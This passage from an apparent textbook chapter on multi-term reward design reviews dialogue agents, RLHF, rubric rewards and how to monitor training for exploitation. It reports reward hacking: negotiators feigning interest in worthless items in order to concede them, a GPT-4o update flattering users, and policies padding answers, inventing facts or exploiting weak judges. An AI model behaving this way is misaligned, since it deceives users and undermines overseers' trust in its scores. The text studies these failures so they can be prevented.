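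Walker and colleagues point out that the formula also lacks a term to reward better suggestions, so a system that exchanges the required facts correctly with the caller gets no extra credit for suggesting an express train instead of a slow one.

### Negotiators that drove too hard a bargain

Negotiation seems to need only one reward term, because the value of a deal is easy to measure. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. The reward had no term for language and was simply the value of the items the agent obtained, or zero if the two sides failed to agree.

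The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another copy of the imitation model. When Lewis and colleagues updated both copies, the models' language drifted away from human English, because the reward did not depend on whether anyone else could understand it. The researchers therefore froze the partner and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The supervised updates kept the agent's language closer to human English without adding a language term to the reward.

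They also tested a planning method in which the agent simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages, then sent the one with the best expected result. The table shows average scores out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
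| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the model but lowered it against people, both with and without planning. Lewis and colleagues correctly emphasise that the trained agents did better in the deals they completed, but an evaluation of a negotiator should also count the deals it loses. The falls in score are small, but the pattern fits the definition of reward hacking.

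The trained agents often rephrased the same demand every turn. The imitation model tended to give in, but people often preferred to end the negotiation with nothing. Some agents pretended to want worthless items so they could later "concede" them. The reward had no term for honesty, so it did not penalize this tactic.

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent bad English by separating language from strategy. Their system reduces each message to a simple act, such as proposing a price of $150. A manager chooses the next act, and a generator finds a suitable sentence in the human dialogues and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can't teach the system to write bad English.

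"Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues" tested three rewards separately in a task where a buyer and seller haggle over used goods. Utility rewarded a good price for the agent, fairness rewarded similar outcomes for both sides, and length rewarded a long conversation. Failure to agree earned −1 under all three. The comparison agents chose words directly and were trained without the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues had used. People negotiated with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human the agents' behaviour was.

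| Training | Rating when choosing words | Rating when choosing acts | Deals when choosing words | Deals when choosing acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 75% | 84% |
| Utility | 1.7 | 2.8 | 31% | 22% |
| Fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 75% | 68% |
| Length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 85% | 40% |

The agents that chose words ended up repeating a few stock sentences. The three most frequent sentences made up 82 per cent of the utility agent's output and 100 per cent of the output of each of the other two. Separating strategy from wording largely fixed the repetition, but not the strategy. The utility manager did not move from its price and completed only 22 per cent of negotiations. Its average utility of 1.00 appears to cover completed deals only. Counting each failure as −1, as in training, gives 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the manager trained only to imitate. Likewise,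 the fairness manager reached less fair deals with people than the imitation manager did.

He and colleagues blame the simulated partner, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence. A hand-written rule for splitting the difference did better with people. An agent that combined this rule with a learned choice of acts completed 75 per cent of negotiations and received a rating of 3.6. Adding a politeness term to the utility reward might have made the refusals more pleasant, but without a simulated partner that sometimes walked away, the agent would still have learned that refusing works.

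### Three terms for open-ended chat

Casual conversation doesn't end in a deal that can be measured. Moskovitz and colleagues scored their model's utterances against what a person had said next, but many other replies may be just as good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues instead rewarded three general qualities: ease of answering, information flow and semantic coherence.

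For ease of answering, they listed dull replies that conversation models often give, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded utterances that were unlikely to provoke them. *Improving a sequence-to-sequence nlp model using a reinforcement learning policy algorithm* (2022) restates the formula as

r1 = −(1/N) · Σ (1/n) · log p(dull reply | utterance)

The sum runs over the N dull replies on the list, n is the number of tokens in each reply, and p is the probability that an existing conversation model gives that reply. A dull reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 before averaging, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. A good question can earn this reward by inviting a specific answer, but so can a bizarre remark that makes every reply on the list unlikely.

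The information-flow term rewards new information at each turn and discourages repetition. A bizarre remark may also score well on this term, so the reward needs the coherence term too. The coherence term uses the probability of the utterance given the previous two turns, and the probability of the preceding turn given the utterance. An all-purpose reply such as "I see" should score badly on the second measure because it could follow almost anything.

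The final reward is a weighted sum of the three terms. Training starts from a model that has already learned to respond through supervised learning, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, so the agent doesn't have to learn grammar from the reward.

Lewis and colleagues credit this method with improving measures such as diversity, while He and colleagues cite it as a case where reinforcement learning made utterances repetitive. If He and colleagues are right, the term intended to prevent repetition was not enough. All three scores depend on language models, so exploiting errors in those models could raise the whole reward without making the conversation any better for a person.

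### Teachers

A teaching agent has to be informative and coherent. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) trained a teacher bot with a coverage term for how much information it conveyed and a coherence term for how well its utterances fitted together. The bot trained only on coverage conveyed more but became so incoherent that it did worse overall than the baseline system. Training only on coherence made the bot more coherent, but it told the student too little. Training on both terms sacrificed some coverage for a large gain in coherence, and the resulting bot beat the baseline.

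A tutor that helps with exercises faces a harder trade-off, because telling the student the answer is the easiest way to get a problem solved. Suppose the reward is

R = solved − λ·leaked

where solved is 1 if the student gets the right answer and leaked is 1 if the tutor gives it away. The following figures are made up. A student who hears the answer gets the problem right 95 per cent of the time. With hints, the student solves 60 per cent of ordinary problems and 20 per cent of hard ones.

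If λ is zero, giving the answer always earns more than giving hints. At λ = 0.5, giving the answer earns 0.45 on average, which is less than hints earn on an ordinary problem (0.60) but more than they earn on a hard one (0.20). The tutor would therefore give hints on ordinary problems and leak the answers to hard ones. An average leak rate would hide this, so the designer should check leaks separately at each level of difficulty.

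Raising λ to 1 makes leaking unprofitable on both kinds of problem, but the tutor also loses more reward when the leak detector wrongly flags a conversation. Suppose the detector flags 15 per cent of conversations with genuine hints. Giving hints on a hard problem then earns 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 on average. If students solve 10 per cent of hard problems unaided, the tutor earns more by giving no help. A more accurate detector would reduce this problem, but a larger penalty would make it worse.

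Neither term measures learning directly. A suitable held-out measure would be whether the student can later solve a similar problem without the tutor.

### Several social goals at once

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for role-played conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. GPT-4o, a larger language model, scored finished conversations on seven dimensions: goal completion, relationship, knowledge gained, believability, secret-keeping, social rules and material benefit. The reward combined goal completion, relationship and knowledge with equal weights.

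Because success arrives late in a conversation, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each whole conversation and rate each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1. They multiplied this rating by the conversation's final score to get the utterance's reward. For example, an utterance with a contribution of 0.25 in a conversation that scored 8 for its goal would get 2. They rescaled the results for each dimension to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. They then trained a reward model to predict this average from the conversation so far, and used that model to train the agent with GRPO.

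Dividing credit among utterances by their contribution made a large difference. With this method, the agent's average goal completion in 14 hard scenarios was 7.21 out of 10. When every utterance received the full goal score, the average was 5.61, which was worse than the 6.76 the agent achieved by imitation alone. The next table compares reward terms, all using contribution-based credit.

| Reward terms | Goal completion | Believability |
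|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 9.01 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 8.99 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 8.96 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 8.99 |
| Believability | 6.93 | 8.98 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 9.01 |
| The same three plus believability | 6.30 | 8.78 |

The relationship term helped the agent reach its goal as much as the goal term did. However, adding believability to the successful combination cut goal completion by 1.51 points and also lowered believability. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with the goal and interfered with the reward model's training. The rescaling may also have contributed. Like normalising each term separately, it can amplify arbitrary distinctions, in this case between equally believable utterances.

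The effects of changing the weights are also hard to explain. Doubling any one of the three original weights lowered goal completion to between 7.05 and 7.41. Doubling the weight on the goal gave the lowest score, slightly below that of an agent trained on the goal alone. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, but measuring how much would require repeated runs.

Yu and colleagues tested for reward hacking by changing the conversation partner and the evaluator. The agent trained on three reward terms beat the agent trained on the goal alone with all five partners, by 0.10 to 0.84 points, and under all five evaluators, by 0.56 to 0.90. Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is not due to reward hacking. The partner swaps are useful evidence, since the negotiators failed because they had adapted to one compliant partner. The evaluator swaps are weaker because every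 evaluator was a language model, and different models may share the same biases.

GPT-4o rated the three-term agent 0.60 points higher than the goal-only agent, but people rated it only 0.09 points higher (5.89 against 5.80). People rated both agents above an earlier method, which scored 5.41. The human comparison used only 28 conversations per method, so it can't rule out a larger benefit, but it gives little support for the extra terms.

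Secret-keeping, which had no term in the reward, got worse after training on three terms. On a scale from −10 (a critical leak) to 0 (no secrets revealed), the average across all 90 scenarios fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after this training. An average this close to zero could still include a few serious leaks. The cause is unclear, because the agents trained on relationship or knowledge alone scored −0.03. Anyone planning to use such an agent with confidential information would need to measure secret-keeping separately.

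### When silence looks like good manners

In spoken dialogue, an agent's timing can also go wrong. A full-duplex speech model listens and talks at the same time, so it has to decide whether a sound from the user is an interruption or a backchannel, such as "mm-hm", that invites it to continue. In *STEERDUPLEX*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter full-duplex model with rewards for waiting through pauses, answering promptly, yielding to interruptions and continuing through backchannels.

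The yielding term could give credit to a model that never spoke, because it would be silent after the user interrupted, just like a model that had stopped talking. Tyagi and colleagues closed this loophole by giving credit only if the model had been speaking before the interruption. They also added a continuity term that encouraged the model to keep answering for about four seconds, and an audio check that rejected silent or damaged recordings.

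Each small experiment on these shortcuts trained models on one family of rewards, then tested 96 new rollouts from each model. A shared diagnostic measured how well the models handled two-way conversation.

| Training reward | Reward obtained | Empty rollouts out of 96 | Shared diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript quality | 0.329 | 47 | 0.055 |
| Match to a reference recording | 0.336 | 41 | 0.000 |
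| Audio quality | 0.522 | 41 | 0.000 |
| Promptness | 0.670 | 25 | 0.000 |
| All families combined | 0.554 | 4 | 0.371 |

The model trained only to be prompt earned a reward of 0.670 but scored zero on the diagnostic, and about a quarter of its rollouts were empty. Each row uses a different reward, so the rows can be compared by the diagnostic and the number of empty rollouts rather than by reward. The model trained on the combined reward was clearly best on both, although four of its rollouts were still empty.

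This is good evidence that each of the four rewards was inadequate by itself. It is weaker evidence that combining them helped, because the combined reward also included terms for interaction, instruction-following and safety that the other models weren't trained on. The interaction term alone might have produced much of the improvement. Tyagi and colleagues present the experiments as examples of failure and don't claim that this combination is necessary.

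They trained their main model separately, in two stages, using GDPO to normalise each reward term. The timing terms had a weight of 1.0, a language model's judgement of the transcript had 0.75, and continuity had 0.5. The second stage added a term with a weight of 2.0 for continuing through backchannels and background noise. After reinforcement learning, the model responded correctly to 82.5 per cent of interruptions, up from 72.5, and spoke too soon in 9 per cent of pauses, down from 26.5. It continued correctly after 80.6 per cent of backchannels, up from 71.4.

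The continuity terms probably contributed to this. A model trained without them kept talking for 1.10 seconds after a backchannel, compared with 2.60 seconds before reinforcement learning and 3.20 seconds for the final model. The runs also differed in data and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these terms.

Longer second-stage training undid some of the gain, as the model became worse at recognising when it didn't need to yield. The reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.450 to 0.793, but the time the model kept talking after a backchannel fell from 3.20 to 2.00 seconds, which was shorter than before any reinforcement learning. The reward for coping with noise, which includes continuing to talk, fell from 1.96 to 0.77.

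Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to interference between the terms but haven't identified the mechanism. They note that a term can't counteract the others once it saturates, as it would here if every rollout in a group stopped equally early. The evidence comes from two snapshots of one run, so it can't show when the decline began. It is still a reason for designers to track yielding and continuing separately.

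The table below collects the exploits and failures observed in these dialogue systems.

| Term | Intended behaviour | What happened when it stood alone or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal | Negotiate good terms | Alone: agents repeated their demands and people walked away |
| Fairness | Reach similar outcomes for both sides | Alone: an agent choosing words used only three sentences |
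| Conversation length | Keep the other person engaged | Alone: an agent choosing words repeated generic sentences until its partner made an offer |
| Human-like language | Stay intelligible and varied | Missing: agents drifted from English or fell back on stock sentences |
| Coverage | Convey information | Alone: the teacher bot became incoherent |
| Coherence | Make utterances fit together | Alone: the teacher bot conveyed too little |
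| Secret-keeping | Protect private information | Missing: the social agent revealed more secrets |
| Promptness | Answer without delay | Alone: 25 of 96 spoken rollouts were empty |
| Transcript quality | Give a good answer | Alone: 47 of 96 spoken rollouts were empty |
| Yielding | Stop when the user interrupts | Without a check for earlier speech: silence earned credit |
| Continuity | Finish an answer despite backchannels | Missing: the model stopped 1.10 seconds after a backchannel |

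## Rewards for chat assistants trained on human preferences

Most requests to a chat assistant have no outcome that a program can check, such as a booking or the value of a negotiated deal, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the assistant to produce answers that people would choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the assistant's answers. According to Lambert, the resulting signal is a proxy at best, so developers nearly always add a second term that limits how far training can move the assistant from its starting point.

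### The reward model and the KL penalty

A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). Fitting it usually means minimising

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over many pairs of answers, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Verma's gate. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, this loss is 0.13. If it scores it 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

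The reward for training the assistant is then

R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here the reference model, π_ref, is usually the assistant before reinforcement learning, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and the trained assistant gives it once in ten. The penalty for that answer is β · log 100, or 0.92 points at β = 0.2. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the assistant's own answers.

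The penalty is used because a reward model is most reliable for answers like those it learned from, as Dai and colleagues found. Li, Ju and Shroff's formula for the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where β is the penalty's weight, so a smaller β magnifies any error in r. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a flattering answer 0.5 points above a candid one, and the reference model flatters 1 per cent of the time. The best policy then flatters about 2.7 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6 per cent of the time at β = 0.05.

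But the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, and it gives little protection against faults that the reference model already has. If the reference model flatters 20 per cent of the time, an assistant can flatter every time and incur a penalty of at most β · log 5, which is only 0.32 points at β = 0.2.

Many developers replace the single preference score with a weighted sum of scores for separate qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. This lets them adjust each quality but brings back the problems of weighted sums.

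### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic in harmful ways. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. For each update, it tests many small changes independently and then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

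Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 below a candid one, the thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.6, and another change favours it by 0.5. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 with only the thumbs signal added, and by 0.5 with only the other change. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. The two changes need not interact, because their effects add up and training favours the answer with the higher total. Testing one change at a time would find no problem unless the test also measured how much of the candid answer's lead was left.

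User ratings are a plausible source of the trouble. OpenAI acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, described in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), had already found evidence of the same bias in paid evaluators, who were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test also could not serve as a held-out check on this change, because its measures included thumbs ratings and side-by-side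 preferences, and a model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings could do well on those by flattering people.

OpenAI's first repair was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model. For later releases, it promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
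- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These commitments concern testing and release. OpenAI did not announce any change to how it would weight thumbs ratings in training.

OpenAI later widened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, and compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on October 3. OpenAI reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. This figure concerns a later model and is not evidence about what went wrong in April.

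OpenAI called its explanation for April an early assessment. The company published no weights and no comparison with a model retrained without the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account is good evidence of what the company knew and decided before the launch, but weaker on which change caused the behaviour.

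### Rebuilding a learned reward from visible features

A reward model gives a score without reasons, so a developer can't tell how much of it is for length, relevance or agreement. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tried to rebuild such a score from features that anyone can compute, using StarlingRM-34B, a large open reward model, as the reference. They wrote a formula, trained 7-billion-parameter language models on it with a KL penalty, and scored the models' answers to 805 prompts every 500 steps. They considered the formula successful if its score and the reference score kept rising together.

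They used four features:

- **Length:** the number of words divided by 100.
- **Variety:** the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences.
- **Relevance to the question:** the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer.
- **Similarity to a reference answer:** the same calculation, with a known good answer in place of the question.

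The formulas multiply features instead of adding them. An answer has almost as many three-word sequences as words, so length times variety is roughly the number of different sequences divided by 100. An assistant therefore gets no extra reward for repeating a paragraph, but it still gets more for adding new text that is off topic. This is why Kim and Seo also needed the relevance feature.

Kim and Seo's final formula depends on the type of question. For an open-ended question, such as how to make a good first impression, it multiplies length, variety and relevance. For a closed question, such as how many films a series has, it leaves out length and multiplies variety by similarity to the reference answer. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83 per cent of its decisions in a sample of 100.

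The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's score and the reference score, for models trained on two datasets. The last two columns describe the answers of the models trained on the first dataset. Before reinforcement learning, the first-dataset model's answers averaged 126 tokens, and 85.9 per cent of their sentences were on topic.

| Training reward | Correlation, first dataset | Correlation, second dataset | Average tokens | On-topic sentences |
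|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 | 76.5% |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 | 81.6% |
| Length × variety × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% |
| Final formula, by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 | 85.1% |

The models exploited length when it was the only reward feature, and relevance alone also failed to raise the reference score. Combinations that included both features worked much better.

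Kim and Seo's correlation of 0.99 compares only the trends of two scores over about ten checkpoints. Any two scores that rise steadily will correlate strongly, so the figure doesn't show that the formula reproduces how the reference model scores answers. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the final formula picked the better answer 59.5 per cent of the time and the reference model 85.1 per cent. The formula without question types picked it 45.4 per cent of the time, worse than chance, even though its correlation in training was 0.86. For general questions where helpfulness was the aim, training on the formulas raised the reference model's scores, but the formulas don't explain how that model compares two particular answers.

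The reference model was also an imperfect proxy. When Kim and Seo trained an assistant directly on its scores, the assistant won 44.0 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 23.2 per cent. But on a separate set of language tasks with definite answers, its score for word overlap with the correct answers halved, from 34.9 to 17.3. The final formula raised the win rate less, to 37.2 per cent, but left the overlap score at 34.9. Without the distinction between question types, the overlap score fell to 22.6, so rewarding length on closed questions probably caused much of the earlier drop.

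Multiplying the features worked modestly better than adding them. When they were added together, answers grew from 165 to 199 tokens, the share of wins fell by one percentage point, and the score on the other tasks dropped to 31.4.

### Separate reward models for long answers

Kim and Seo took a single score apart after the event. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had already tried keeping the qualities separate from the start. Their model, T5-large, answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the faulty parts of its answers instead of only choosing between whole answers, and Wu and colleagues used the marks to train three reward models:

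- The **relevance** model gives each clause +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- The **factuality** model gives each sentence +1, or −1 if it is false or the passages don't support it.
- The **completeness** model gives the whole answer one score for how much of the needed information it contains.

The weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and a KL penalty applied to every token.

Scoring an answer in parts lets the algorithm locate faults. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate scores cancelled, so the total was essentially the same as a single score for the finished text. Even so, average toxicity fell from 0.192 for GPT-2, the starting model, to 0.081 with sentence-level scores and 0.130 with a single score.

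For the question-answering model, they removed each reward model in turn and trained again.

| Reward models used | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

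Without the relevance model, the assistant copied long stretches of the passages. Each extra sentence adds to the factuality reward if it is more likely than not to pass. Copied sentences usually pass, and copying also raises completeness. Only the relevance model penalised padding. Without the factuality model, the assistant tended to answer without consulting the passages, and it invented facts. The share of sentences judged faulty rose from 17.5 to 36.0 per cent. Without the completeness model, answers were concise and mostly accurate but missed relevant information.

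The scores in the table come from the same three reward models that supplied the training signal. The relevance model matched human labels on only 69.6 per cent of clauses and the factuality model on 77.8 per cent of sentences, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Measuring the changes in length doesn't require those models, and Wu and colleagues saw the copying and the invented facts when they read the answers.

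The three reward terms also conflicted when used together. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer length from 110 to 75 and the share of sentences judged factual from 86.0 to 76.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall, since an answer that includes more of the necessary information usually includes more unnecessary information too.

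In a human evaluation of 200 questions, people preferred the model trained on three rewards in 30.5 per cent of cases (about 61) and the model trained on a single preference score in 24.5 per cent (about 49), a gap that could easily be chance. The evidence that the three-reward model has fewer faults of each kind is stronger than the evidence that its answers are better overall.

### Rubrics: a different list of terms for every prompt

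Wu and colleagues used T5-large, which is very small by current standards, and applied the same three criteria to every question. Recent work gives each prompt its own written list of criteria, called a rubric. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats ordinary training on checkable answers as the special case with one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes uses for rubrics even where an answer is checkable, such as penalising a mathematical proof that reaches the right result through a false step.

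A rubric shows what the reward is for, but it can have dozens of terms, and the agent can exploit any of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with three frontier models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

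Some of that rise could occur without more exploitation, because once real progress slows, fewer of the new credits are genuine and the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the total. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36.0 per cent of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some, such as a blood test without the follow-up visit. In 34.6 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29.4 per cent, the answer covered a related subject but not the specific point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

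Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. After the model was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, the three checkers preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the contents of the rubrics explain this. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6 per cent. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it might mislead. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the rubrics, and they trained only once in each setting.

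### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used a language model to score its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on held-out criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

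Edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 cases revealed the incentive before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than an ordinary paraphrase did. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key advice if it also gained a medical term.

The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria but changed how they combined them. One version sorted the criteria into groups and applied a gate within each group, giving credit only if the answer met all of the group's criteria. In another version, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

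| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, averaged over three runs. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost nothing. These runs had no KL penalty, and adding one didn't help. At β = 0.04, appropriateness recovered only because the model stayed close to its untrained state and stopped learning.

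The sum therefore explains about a third of the medical loss, and Mahmoud and colleagues' missing criteria could explain much of the rest. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can still earn reward. Its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Supervised training on a released set of answers to the same kind of prompts scored even higher on appropriateness (66.3) but lowered accuracy on medical exam questions.

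The damage also depends on the subject. In a comparison across four fields, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, two judges without a rubric compared the same pairs of answers, and one preferred the untrained model 1.2 per cent of the time while the other preferred it 90.3 per cent of the time. Judges without a rubric are therefore an uncertain standard too, which weakens any conclusion that rests on them alone, including part of Mahmoud and colleagues' argument.

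Several groups are now changing the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the rubric varies between steps. If the criteria have equal weights and every step keeps the same number of them, the average reward is unchanged, and any benefit would have to come from this variation. The method also can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

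## Noticing exploitation and repairing the reward

A policy can develop a fault that no reward term measures, even as the score on every term rises. To catch it, developers need a log of each term, a measure of the outcome that isn't part of the reward, and time to read the agent's outputs. Once they find an exploit, they have to choose a repair that doesn't just lead the agent to another one.

### What to record during training

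A workable routine has four parts:

1. **Log every term separately.** For each rollout, save each term's raw score and weighted value, the transcript, and simple counts such as length and number of turns. Verma's log for the search agent also held the search queries, the retrieved documents and a label for the kind of failure. On one set of questions, the agent mostly found the right evidence but gave an imprecise answer. On another, the search tool failed to find obscure people and places. These failures look the same in an accuracy figure but need different repairs.
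2. **Track a held-out measure.** Run it at fixed intervals, with the same questions, prompts, length limits and rules for extracting answers. Changing these settings can reverse a result. One model that Verma trained beat its starting version by 16.7 percentage points when it answered directly, but lost to it by 23.6 points when both could reason at length first.
3. **Read transcripts.** Fix the schedule in advance, so that a healthy-looking curve doesn't become a reason to skip a reading. Take some rollouts at random and some from among the highest-scoring, where exploits are most likely to be. If 5 per cent of rollouts contain an exploit, a random sample of 20 will include at least one about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 50 about 92 per cent of the time.
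4. **Rescore samples with a judge that had no part in training.** Give it saved rollouts from several points in the run and compare its scores with those of the training judge. Yu and colleagues' evaluator swaps were a check of this kind. Have people rate some of the same rollouts too, because two language models may share a bias.

The clearest warning of exploitation is a reward that rises while the held-out measure falls, as in the run that led Verma to gate the reward. A flat reward is harder to interpret. If the rollouts within most groups have identical scores, the agent is learning little from them. If the scores within groups still vary, the agent may be improving before it appears in the reward curve. This delay was roughly 50 to 100 steps in Verma's runs, but it will differ elsewhere.

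### Reward curves that rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate answers throughout many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and scored the answers with the large one, which they treated as the true reward.

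They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the true reward well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

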